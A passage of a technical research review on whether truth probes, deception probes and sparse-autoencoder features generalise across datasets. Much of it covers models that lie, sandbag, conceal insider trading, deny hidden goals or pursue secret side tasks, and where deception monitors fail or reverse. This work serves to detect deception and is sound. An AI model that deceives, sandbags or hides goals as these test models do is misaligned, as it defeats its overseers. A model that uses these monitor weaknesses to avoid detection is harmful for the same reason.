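Both columns flatten out as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. In eight combinations of model, layer and subject matter, covering 24 datasets, the fit was between 0.94 and 0.99, compared with 0.06 to 0.72 for the ordinary cosine. The fit dropped to 0.79 when the reference probe was a difference of averages instead of a logistic regression, and to 0.83 when Σ covered only the variation within each class. In simulations, very unequal or weakly separated classes also spoiled the fit.

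The measure can't predict transfer to a domain without labels, because computing it requires the target domain's covariance and a probe trained on that domain's labels. Anyone who has those can measure the transfer directly.

### Removing directions one at a time

A pooled probe gives one direction that works in several domains, but it doesn't show whether the model also has directions that work in only one domain. Ying and colleagues looked for both kinds of direction with a two-stage procedure that uses concept erasure, which removes information about a label from the activations.

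1. Train a probe on all domains together, and scale its direction v to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every activation h by replacing h with h − (h · v)v.
3. Train a new pooled probe on what remains, remove its direction as well, and repeat. This gives a series of perpendicular directions that were all fitted to every domain.
4. Do the same for groups of similar domains, to remove what only those domains share.
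5. Train probes on one domain at a time, using what is left.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical truth to 1.00 on a test in which the model lies about insider trading, and the next four also did well across domains. After the second stage, the probes mostly remained accurate in their own domain but were close to chance elsewhere. The paper gives the number of shared directions removed before step 5 as 14 in the main text but 22 in an appendix.

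The drop to chance elsewhere is partly built into the method. Removing (1, 0, 0) in the example leaves a shift of (0, 2, 0) in A and (0, −2, 0) in B, which are opposites. In general, if the removed direction is the average of all the shifts, the remainders must add up to zero, so on average they can't agree. The direction that logistic regression finds isn't exactly the average, but the tendency should be similar. The high accuracy within each domain is better evidence that something specific to the domain remains, though it may not be truth. Gemini wrote most of the statements, and a quirk in how it wrote the false ones in one domain would look like a domain-specific truth direction. A text-only floor for each domain would help to tell the two apart.

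A second method, LEACE, changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from reading a label from them. Ying and colleagues used it to erase one type of truth at a time and then retrained the probes. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data, so they didn't depend on the erased information. Their transfer to further domains held up in some cases and fell sharply in others, depending on which type had been erased. This suggests that some directions serve several domains but not all of them. The team also fitted a simple model of shared subspaces to these scores, and the model assigned the most capacity to subspaces common to three to six domains.

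### Do these directions change the model's answers?

To test this, Ying and colleagues took 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA that had not been used to find the directions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name, and measured how much more probable the correct one was under Llama-3.1-8B. They then added a truth direction at layer 15 with a strength of −2 and measured again.

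Domain-specific directions raised the log of the ratio between the two probabilities by 0.05 on average, and the general directions lowered it by 0.07. The odds in favour of the correct answer therefore rose by about 5% or fell by about 7%, which are small effects. They were larger, at +0.10 and −0.11, on the tenth of the questions where the model already favoured the correct answer most strongly. The two kinds of truth direction were compared with each other, not with random directions.

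Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a superposition, or sum, of specific directions, with only the specific ones influencing the answers. The general direction would then be like (2, 0, 1) in the example, which works as a detector in domain A, but adding it to an activation there also pushes the activation along an axis that matters only in C. The direction specific to sycophancy hurt the answers even more than the general direction did, which fits this account.

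The results for the "specific" directions are harder to explain. Most of these directions improved answers on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge that none of them had been fitted to, although the procedure is meant to isolate directions that don't carry over. Several of them came from other factual datasets, so perhaps they still had something in common. Alternatively, a direction might be useless for classifying statements in another domain and still affect the answers there.

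### Comparing base models with chat models

A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and answer users. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the four non-ethical types of truth and tested them on sycophantic lying. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The later training therefore seems to cause part of the ordinary transfer failure, which the paper offers as a possible reason why chat models are more sycophantic. In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only under much stronger regularisation. Since 0.74 is already a weak score, most of the difficulty of detecting sycophancy doesn't come from chat training.

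Two tasks can also use the same parts of a model without sharing a direction. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) ranked attention heads by how strongly their output differs between true and false statements, and again by how strongly it differs between users with correct and mistaken opinions. Across twelve models, a median of 67% of the top heads appeared in both rankings. In the five models tested on matters of opinion, where nothing is true or false, agreement involved many of the same heads. However, its direction was almost perpendicular to the one for factual correctness.

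Pandey reports transfer between sycophancy and factual lying on Gemma models, with an AUROC of 0.83, using the subspace the two tasks share. This need not contradict the near-chance scores Ying and colleagues found. Pandey reads the activations at the end of the prompt, where they may encode that the user is wrong, while Ying and colleagues read them during the model's reply.

The overlap also doesn't prove that the shared heads do the same job in both tasks. When Pandey disabled them in Gemma-2-2B, sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, but accuracy in judging facts only went from 69% to 70%. The heads help the model resist a mistaken user, but it can evidently judge facts without them.

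### What a pooled probe can prove

If separate probes work in every domain but a well-trained pooled probe does not, there is probably no single linear direction at that layer that works for all the domains. This would happen if the shifts in two domains were exact opposites, such as (1, 2, 0) and (−1, −2, 0). A pooled probe's success is much weaker evidence that a direction is general, because some direction will always fit every training domain if none of the shifts is a weighted sum of the others. Ten domains in the 8,192 dimensions of Llama-3.3-70B should nearly always meet that condition.

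The pooled probe's performance is more informative. Suppose ten domains have perpendicular shifts of equal length and the noise is the same in every direction. The best single direction then separates the classes in each domain by only 1/√10 as much as that domain's own probe does. If each domain's own probe has an AUROC of 0.99, the pooled probe gets only 0.77. The probe that Ying and colleagues trained on ten domains lost very little, so either the domains' shifts overlap or their classes are much further apart than an AUROC near 1 can show.

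The directions for different truth types may overlap, and a probe may also add unrelated directions together. The transfer among the five truth types points to overlap. The follow-up by Ying and colleagues estimates that the distance between the classes is more than 20 times the spread within them on every dataset, which would let a probe add unrelated directions together and still separate the classes. That estimate is surely too high, because it comes from the examples used for fitting, and there were always fewer of these than dimensions.

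Under either possibility, we still don't know what happens in a new domain. If we add a domain D with a shift of (1, 0, −2) to the example, the probe trained on A, B and C scores 0.5 on it, because the probe points along (2, 0, 1) and its dot product with D's shift is 2 − 2 = 0. The probe trained only on A and B would have scored 0.92. One direction, (3, 0, 1), beats chance in all four domains, but nobody could have known to choose it without data from D.

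In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues trained the pooled probe on examples from every domain on which they tested it. They never left a domain out of training, as in the leave-one-out tests that David and colleagues ran on probes for malicious prompts. The nearest result is the transfer from four types of truth to sycophantic lying, where the chat models scored about 0.6. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

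Pooling can also reduce accuracy in the domains it covers, as in domain A of the example, where the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.92. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a single universal probe for detecting deception improved the AUROC by 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception could improve it by 0.108. The 0.108 figure is an upper limit because they chose the matches after seeing the results.

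Liu and colleagues had already tested pooled truth probes on unseen tasks in 2024. They assembled 49 datasets of correct and incorrect answers, covering 17 tasks. They trained on 14 of the tasks and kept three for testing: answering short questions from memory, summarising, and completing a text. They also chose the probe's settings using only the training tasks. The table gives the average accuracy for Llama-2-7B-chat on the eight test datasets, where guessing gets 50%.

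| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, a single dataset | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from the 14 other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other datasets for the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All datasets, including the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |

The probe trained on TruthfulQA had an accuracy of 82.3% on that dataset, so its near-chance scores elsewhere could easily have been mistaken for evidence that no general direction exists. Training on many other tasks recovered a direction that worked much better on the same eight datasets. The improvement came from the variety of the data, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

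The last row shows the kind of pooled probe that Ying and colleagues trained. For logistic regression, the accuracy in that row overstates accuracy on an unseen task by about ten points, or a third of the margin over guessing. The difference of averages lost only about one point on an unseen task, but it was much less accurate than logistic regression when trained on all the tasks.

About 70% is a modest score, given that asking the model whether an answer was correct got 64.8%. On Mistral-7B, the better probe reached 77.1%, well ahead of the best baseline at 64.3%, but on Llama-2-13B-chat it led by only 73.9% to 72.7%. Both baselines use the model itself, so neither measures how well an answer's wording alone predicts whether it is correct. The wording could be a clue here because GPT-4 wrote many of the incorrect answers. On one set of news summaries, logistic regression fell from 90.2%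 to 64.0% when summarising was left out of its training, and part of that drop may have come from being less able to recognise GPT-4's style.

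## Deception probes: high scores on one dataset, uneven transfer to others

A deception probe, unlike a truth probe, is meant to detect when a model is misleading someone, whatever the subject. Developers hope to use such probes to monitor AI systems. The best-known example comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B at layer 22 of 80. In the training data, the model recites a simple fact, such as the size of the blue whale, after an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. The facts are the same under both instructions, and the probe learns to tell which instruction preceded them. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each fact to keep the probe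 from learning whether the finished statement is true.

They then tested the probe on scenarios in which the model actually deceives: it plays a character with a reason to lie, conceals insider trading, or sandbags (deliberately does badly on a test). The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, which is impressive transfer for a probe trained on recited facts.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold where 1% of ordinary chat replies raised a false alarm. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute reported that they could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of single tokens pooled over all replies, instead of the average score of each reply. With the threshold set as the original paper describes,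 the probe caught 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, which measures ranking and doesn't depend on a threshold.

### Training on one deception dataset and testing on another

A retest posted on an online forum in August 2026 used Apollo's role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging responses to train probes as well as test them. It covered five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, one probe was trained on each dataset and tested on the other two, giving 30 cross-dataset tests in total.

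The deception probes had a mean AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from their training dataset, but 0.468 across the 30 cross-dataset tests. The role-play probes scored 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, so in all five models they usually ranked deceptive answers below honest ones. The other 25 tests averaged 0.52.

Multiplying the scores by −1 would raise the reversed results to roughly 0.73 to 0.84, but a monitor has to use the same sign for every input, so the flip would also ruin the probe where it works. On Llama-3.1-8B, the role-play probe's result on its own dataset would fall from 0.936 to 0.064. Finding out whether a dataset needs the flip requires labelled examples from it, and anyone who has those could train a probe on them.

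The retest doesn't refute Apollo's result. It reproduced all nine published AUROCs exactly from the released scores, but it couldn't run the 70B probe on smaller models because their activations have different dimensions. The 70B model also wrote all the responses, so the small models were processing another model's lies and may not have represented them as lies. The datasets also differ in format, with free dialogue for role-play and multiple-choice answers for sandbagging. Even the 1B model's sandbagging probe scored at least 0.99 on its own dataset, which suggests that the text contains an easy cue.

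*The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2025) examines how probes generalise when trained on off-policy text, which is text the probed model did not write itself. Of the probes for eight behaviours, the deception probes lost the most AUROC when the domain of the data changed.

The reversal may depend on the layer. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also trained a role-play probe on Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on Apollo's sandbagging data. Their probe used layer 15 of 32 and scored 0.606, while the retest's probe used a layer just over a quarter of the way up and scored 0.157. Other settings may have differed too, but Poulis and colleagues saw a similar change of sign with depth for negated statements.

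Larger models produce reversals as well. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of lies by open models that were prompted or trained to lie. Existing detectors scored close to chance in many of its settings. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested seven types of probe on four of its datasets, using a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression at two depths. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on half of the same dataset, using activations taken after a follow-up question.

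| What the model lies about | 20% depth | 66% depth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether it is a human or an AI | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| the answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

In the third row, the same type of probe is somewhat useful at one depth of the model and reversed at the other. In the last row, it is reversed at both depths. Using a more flexible probe didn't help. A quadratic classifier averaged 0.42 over the eight scores, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression.

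EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had a similar experience in a July 2026 lie-detection contest with models of 27 to 120 billion parameters. Afterwards, it ran five of its linear probes on a wide range of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on at least one dataset but had a statistically significant reversal on another.

### Honest answers that break an instruction

A reversed ranking means that the probe detects something that correlates with lying in one dataset and with honesty in another. That something may be disobedience. A model trained to be honest usually disobeys its training when it lies, but in a role-play it may have to disobey its instructions to answer honestly.

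*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tests this with 8,916 responses from three models playing 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the basic version, the true answers come from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, so the label can be inferred from the system prompt alone. To remove this cue, a second version places both answers after the character's prompt, where the true answer breaks character.

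A second test isolates obedience. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]", so the truth always breaks the formatting rule. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Shared character prompt | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo: honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
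| Apollo: role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney and colleagues: answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True, false and negated statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes all fail the brackets test, although they came from different datasets. Natarajan and colleagues found a similar error in ordinary language. In one of their test prompts, Gemma-2-9B plays a Boeing spokesperson and has to say whether the company knew about software faults before the 737 MAX crashes. Apollo's type of probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, and it scored 0.374 on the whole set of such questions about known facts. A probe that detects departures from the expected role would behave this way.

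The team that designed the tests also trained the last probe in the table. Its training data includes questions for which the system prompt calls for the wrong answer, with labels based on factual truth. Because this data already separated truth from obedience, the probe's perfect score on the brackets test is partly a result of its training. The character results are better evidence of generality, since no such characters appeared in training and the probe scored above 0.900 in all three models. But there are probably other confounds. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the brackets test and two others, but only 0.171 with the shared character prompt.

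### Which responses count as lies?

In the role-play study, the model's answer when playing a flat-earther counts as a lie because the ordinary assistant would contradict it. If the model in some sense adopts the character's beliefs, that label is wrong, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean the probe failed.

Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. This makes it hard for researchers to train a model to lie, because a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might learn to give the reply automatically. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive. For most of the families, they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

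Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that mention the hidden belief in their written reasoning. In some of these, the belief is that the user is a woman, and the model denies it when asked. To check that the belief affected more than this denial, they gave the models unrelated tasks in which gender matters, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French. Models built on the better of two base models used the hidden gender in 78% of such cases.

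On these verified lies, the median AUROC of Apollo-style probes was 0.75, compared with 0.91 on lies the model was prompted to tell. Balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest replies, fell from 0.85 to 0.52. The probes still ranked the responses fairly well, but with a threshold set on ordinary chat, they classified them barely better than chance.

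The Apollo-style probe also did poorly when a prompt asked the original models to keep the same secret about gender, so the training that instilled the lies may not explain its low scores. The "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted secret, so fine-tuning probably did cause its lower accuracy on the trained models. The verification admits only lies whose underlying belief shows up somewhere in the model's output, and lies that leave no such trace may be harder to detect.

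Labels are also uncertain when models lie without special training. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models each question neutrally, then under pressure, and looked for contradictions. When GPT-5 reviewed the results with all the background information, about 25% of the labels changed. In the category where models favour their own earlier answers, 46% were unstable. Some sycophantic "lies" were probably random changes of answer.

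Even a correct label may not match what people mean by deception. EleutherAI cites a *Liars' Bench* reply that says Ankara is in Turkey, announces a deceptive answer "for the purpose of this exercise", and then says Ankara is in Luxembourg. The final claim is false and contradicts the model's own correct answer, but it doesn't deceive the reader because the reply has already announced the deception.

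Random labelling errors can't explain the strongest reversals, though. A probe trained on half of the hazardous-knowledge dataset scores about 0.95 on the held-out half, so the labels must correspond to something in the activations. The transferred probe scores 0.13, which means it detects something systematically opposed to those labels. The labels could still reflect something other than lying, such as a refusal to help.

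A related problem is that the text can reveal what a model knows. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and followed each with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply is a lie only for the first 60. Three other language models, used as judges and shown only the conversations, told the two groups apart with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently because models tend to know the same things. Whether a judge could answer a question predicted that question's label at about 0.82. A text-only baseline for a deception probe should therefore include a capable language model that reads the transcript, as well as a classifier that counts words.

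### More kinds of lies in the training data

In Apollo's training data the model is told to be dishonest, but in deployment it would more likely deceive because the situation gives it a reason. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Probes trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception scored at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. The two deception directions had cosine similarities of 0.44 to 0.52, where chance is about 0.01.

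These directions also affected what the model wrote. Subtracting the instructed direction turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, while subtracting random directions did so for 35% on average. The percentages are rough because few fabrications were tested, but the gap is large.

Both datasets used generated scenarios in which the system prompt states the relevant fact. The study therefore changed the reason for deceiving but kept much of the format, which makes it a milder test than going from role-play to sandbagging. Even on this milder test, a classifier that Luikham trained on instructed examples to make the finer distinction between fabrication, omission and honesty recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

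Deception may be several things, each needing its own probe. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including evasion, forgery and overt lies. They estimated the upper limit of the gain from matched probes by picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. In a fairer test on generated data of a known type, the matching probe beat the one trained on Apollo's original instructions for 12 of the 16 types, but it ranked among the top three for only eight. Scores from six of the probes had an average correlation of about 0.85, so the model probably doesn't have a separate representation for each of the 16 types.

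Training on a variety of lies doesn't guarantee a general detector. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 models on half of their lie types and tested them on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the held-out types. Combining more datasets didn't close this gap. Training on one form of denied ability helped the models detect deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

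The team fine-tuned the model to answer "Did you lie?" with A or B, so these detectors are classifiers rather than internal directions. Their failure shows that a trained detector can be specific to its data, but it is little evidence about whether the original model has a direction for deception. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning when asked about its own transcripts.

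*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that probes for Gemma 3 models scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Adding other styles to the training data brought the mean AUROC on unseen styles back to about 0.98. Transfer between domains still failed, which Kumar attributes to the geometry of the representations rather than a poor choice of layer. Probes that used a single direction scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal.

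The best evidence for a general detector comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, including deception games, pressure to lie and false reports about tool use. In nearly all of them, the transcript itself shows whether the final statement is false. An audit found a label error rate of 0.74%.

The researchers held out whole settings. In the first group of tests, an AI agent works on a task for a user, and in some runs it also has a hidden side task. The probe has to flag the steps that serve the side task. Earlier steps from the same runs count as negatives, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting the secret instruction. The strongest probes scored 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena benchmark and 0.980 on BashArena, while the best language models monitoring the agent's actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. At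 a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than the main monitor, Kimi K3.

The second group contains lies that aren't evident from the transcript. On Chinese models' false answers to politically sensitive questions, the probes scored at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. They were also tested on eight models that deny having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. They scored above 0.90 on five, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide the user's gender, and 0.63 on a model that sandbags in maths. In the one model not from Cooney and colleagues, the hidden goal is active only when the user is a paying customer. The probe flagged 94% of that model's false denials to paying customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. It seems to track what the model "believes" in its current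 role, so an audit that never triggers the relevant role would miss the goal.

These results are less surprising given the design of the tests. Most of the training transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the tests generally append a similar question before the probe reads the activations. This gives very different tasks a common format, much as Poulis and colleagues' added instructions did for truth probes. On BashArena, the question asks about "a hidden side task", which is exactly what the test contains. Because the model is asked these questions, its own preference between admitting and denying is a natural baseline. This baseline did worse than the best probes on the agent tasks at 1% false alarms, but on the hidden goals its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the strongest type of probe.

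The best probes also combine six layers and many tokens, and some are small transformers, so they aren't single directions. A simple average of linear probes from several layers scored within 0.05 of the best probes on most of the larger models, but on Kimi K3 it scored 0.89 and they scored 0.98. Much of the signal is therefore linear, but the study doesn't show that it lies along a single direction.

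### Separating the explanations

A probe could fail to transfer because it learned surface format, because the labels are doubtful, because there are several distinct kinds of deception, or because no shared representation exists. Successful transfer can also come from format. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 in all six transfers between topics such as history and science on a 1.5B model, but acknowledges that the probe may have learned the single template that all the lies followed.

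Yoo and Skapars come closest to testing whether a probe fails because the model lacks the representation or because the probe's direction was badly chosen. They found the 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the directions along which these activations vary most, and trained several probes within the space these components span.

| Probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
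|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, about 15 components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The last row shows that the space found from role-play contains the information needed to detect sandbagging. The third row shows that weights learned from role-play are nearly enough to detect it if we keep the right components. This suggests that the ordinary probe fails because it also puts weight on features specific to role-play.

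The third row is weaker evidence of a shared representation than it looks. Even if role-play and sandbagging had nothing in common, about half of the 100 components would by chance have a role-play weight with the right sign for sandbagging, and a search that uses sandbagging labels could pick the most useful of them. A control would repeat the search with weights from shuffled role-play labels. If the control also reached about 0.83, the original result would not be evidence of a shared representation.

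The method in the second row avoids this problem, because the language model's predictions of which components would carry over were based only on role-play examples. The method recovered 78% of the gap to the third row for the insider-trading report, but only 25% for sandbagging. This is good evidence that role-play and insider trading share something that an ordinary probe partly misses, but weak evidence that role-play and sandbagging do.

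Telling all four explanations apart would take an experiment that varies format and kind of lie independently. Researchers could have one model produce role-play lies, sandbagging and sycophantic lies, each in both free dialogue and multiple choice, and keep only cases with independent evidence of what the model believes. Ying and colleagues' truth probes also did poorly on sycophantic lies. If format is the problem, probes should transfer between kinds of lies within a format but fail between formats. If there are several kinds of deception, probes should transfer between formats within a kind but fail between kinds. If doubtful labels are the problem, transfer should improve once the unverified cases are removed. A shared linear representation at the probed layer becomes unlikely if, with the format fixed, a probe trained on one kind of lie detects that kind but a probe trained on all the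 others does not. Researchers could run a larger version with the 28 families in *Telling FIBS*, leaving out one family at a time, with and without the follow-up question.

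## Testing sparse autoencoder features outside the data that named them

Researchers name a deception probe before training, when they choose its labels, but they name SAE features only after training, in two main ways.

One way to name a feature is to collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they share. Language models now do much of this work. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a standard procedure. A model reads the passages that activate the feature most, some that activate it less and some that don't activate it at all, then writes a description. It then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will respond to further passages. The description's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual activations. If all the passages come from one corpus, a high score shows only that the description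 fits that corpus.

The second way starts from a labelled dataset. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, rank every feature by

d = | average activation on positive examples − average activation on negative examples |

and keep the features with the largest d. Any difference between the two classes can put a feature at the top. Smith and colleagues found that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only their harmless dataset contained questions. On a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature with an AUROC of 0.82 that fires mostly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space.

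The two methods can also give conflicting results. One feature identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### One neuron, three meanings

The problem is older than SAEs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined single neurons in BERT's last layer. In a dataset of Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about what a song means. In Wikipedia passages, the most activating sentences began with a date and reported a historical event. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or case.

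Pairs of annotators read the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with only 14% of random sets of ten sentences. But they also found patterns for 82% of random directions, so a pattern in the top sentences is weak evidence that a direction represents anything in the model. Across the study's four corpora, a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

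Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of activation space, where each corpus occupies its own region and similar sentences lie close together. The far end of almost any line through a region therefore contains a cluster of similar sentences, but the kind of sentence differs from region to region.

Some directions kept a meaning across corpora. In any one corpus, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of word–neuron pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four corpora, but that is far more than chance would produce. Bolukbasi and colleagues call a direction "dataset-level" if the pattern appears within a single corpus and "global" if it appears in all of them, and they recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

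### The test

The procedure is the same however the feature got its name.

1. Choose the feature on a source dataset, fix its sign and threshold, and write down the name.
2. Train a linear probe on the same source examples, at the same layer and token position.
3. Score both on each target dataset without changing anything.

The probe helps to interpret a failure:

| | Probe still works | Probe fails |
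|---|---|---|
| **Feature still works** | the name survives this shift | the probe had relied on other cues in the source |
| **Feature fails** | the information is there, but this feature misses it | unclear whether the model still has the information |

In the last case, a probe trained on part of the target dataset can show whether the information is there. It helps to compare drops in score as well as the scores themselves. A feature that falls from 0.80 to 0.79 has kept its meaning better than a probe that falls from 0.95 to 0.85, even though the probe is the better detector on both datasets.

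SAE features are exactly zero on most texts, so many pairs of positive and negative examples tie when the AUROC is computed. If a feature never fires on the target, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. If it is zero on all negatives and fires on a share p of the positives, the AUROC is 0.5 + p/2. A feature can therefore score 0.64 if it is always right when it fires but misses 72% of the positives.

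### Whether a question has an answer

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, ran this test on answerability, or whether the model has what it needs to answer a question. They used Gemma 2 and a dictionary of about 131,000 features, and selected features on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions that the passage may or may not answer. On SQuAD, at layer 31, the best features were about 80% accurate and a linear probe was about 90% accurate. They then tested the features and probe on four other datasets without changing them.

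| Target | What makes a question unanswerable | Result at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| IDK | the passage lacks the detail, as in SQuAD | a few features match the probe |
| BoolQ | the passage belongs to another yes/no question | the features do badly |
| Equations | one variable has no value | several features and the probe do well |
| Celebrities | the question asks the age of an unknown person | a few features do well, the probe badly |

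Results were generally worse at layer 20, including on the equations. They also got worse almost everywhere when Heindrich and colleagues selected features on BoolQ instead of SQuAD. Combining several features raised accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets the combinations did no better than the best single feature.

The dictionary contained good features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities at layer 20, but they weren't the ones selected using SQuAD. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the usual way of searching for features fails even when good features are available.

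That conclusion depends on what "good" means, because finding these features required the target's own labels. A worthless feature is likely to score well by chance only on a small dataset. If 131,000 worthless features were independent and had no ties, the best AUROC would be about 0.75 on 100 balanced examples, but only about 0.56 on 2,000. Shortcuts are harder to rule out. For example, a feature for famous names would do very well on the celebrity questions without representing answerability, but it would fail on the equations. To support the wider claim, a feature found on one target has to do well on another. If there are several labelled sources, coefficient retention can flag a feature that was selected because of just one of them.

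### Spurious features and fragile ones

When a probe built from SAE features loses accuracy on new data, it may have picked features that were only accidentally related to the label, or relevant features that don't respond to the new form of the input. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to find out which explanation was right.

The experiments used Gemma-2-9B and eight test datasets that differed from the probes' training data. Three were translations into another language, and two were hard versions of standard tests of grammar and entailment. The other three changed the form of historical figures' names or replaced the figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on the raw activations often generalised better than the SAE probes.

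For three of the tasks on which the SAE probes did poorly, the team took the eight features with the largest d. One language model described each feature, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance. The second model was told to rank a feature low if the shift would expose it as spurious. If spurious features caused the poor results, dropping the low-ranked ones should have improved the probes.

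Pruning from eight features to one raised the AUROC by 0.024 on recognising the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 on entailment. It failed on the third task, identifying politicians. The main text gives an "increase" of 0.077 there, but according to its own argument and the appendix, the change is a loss. The two gains are much smaller than the drops under the shift, so spurious features can't be the main cause of those drops.

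The living-room task shows the other cause. The top feature, described as mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. When the team translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature activated most on the English version and not at all on the French. The description fit the data it was based on, but "the English phrase 'living room'" would have been more accurate.

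The ranking by description was also unreliable. The feature ranked last of the eight, whose description was about laboratory equipment, scored highest in French (0.648). Nobody investigated why, and its lead over the living-room feature is too small to be meaningful with 300 test examples.

A feature that fires on ungrammatical sentences did not match some labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. By the majority vote of three language models, 25% of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was more accurate than both logistic regression and a probe with 128 features. But the three were about equally accurate over all the relabelled sentences, so the feature must have been less accurate than the probes on the correctly labelled ones.

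### Harmful requests behind new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues expected SAE features to do better on unfamiliar data than dense probes (ordinary linear probes that use the whole activation), because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less room to pick up shortcuts. They tested this on harmful intent, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

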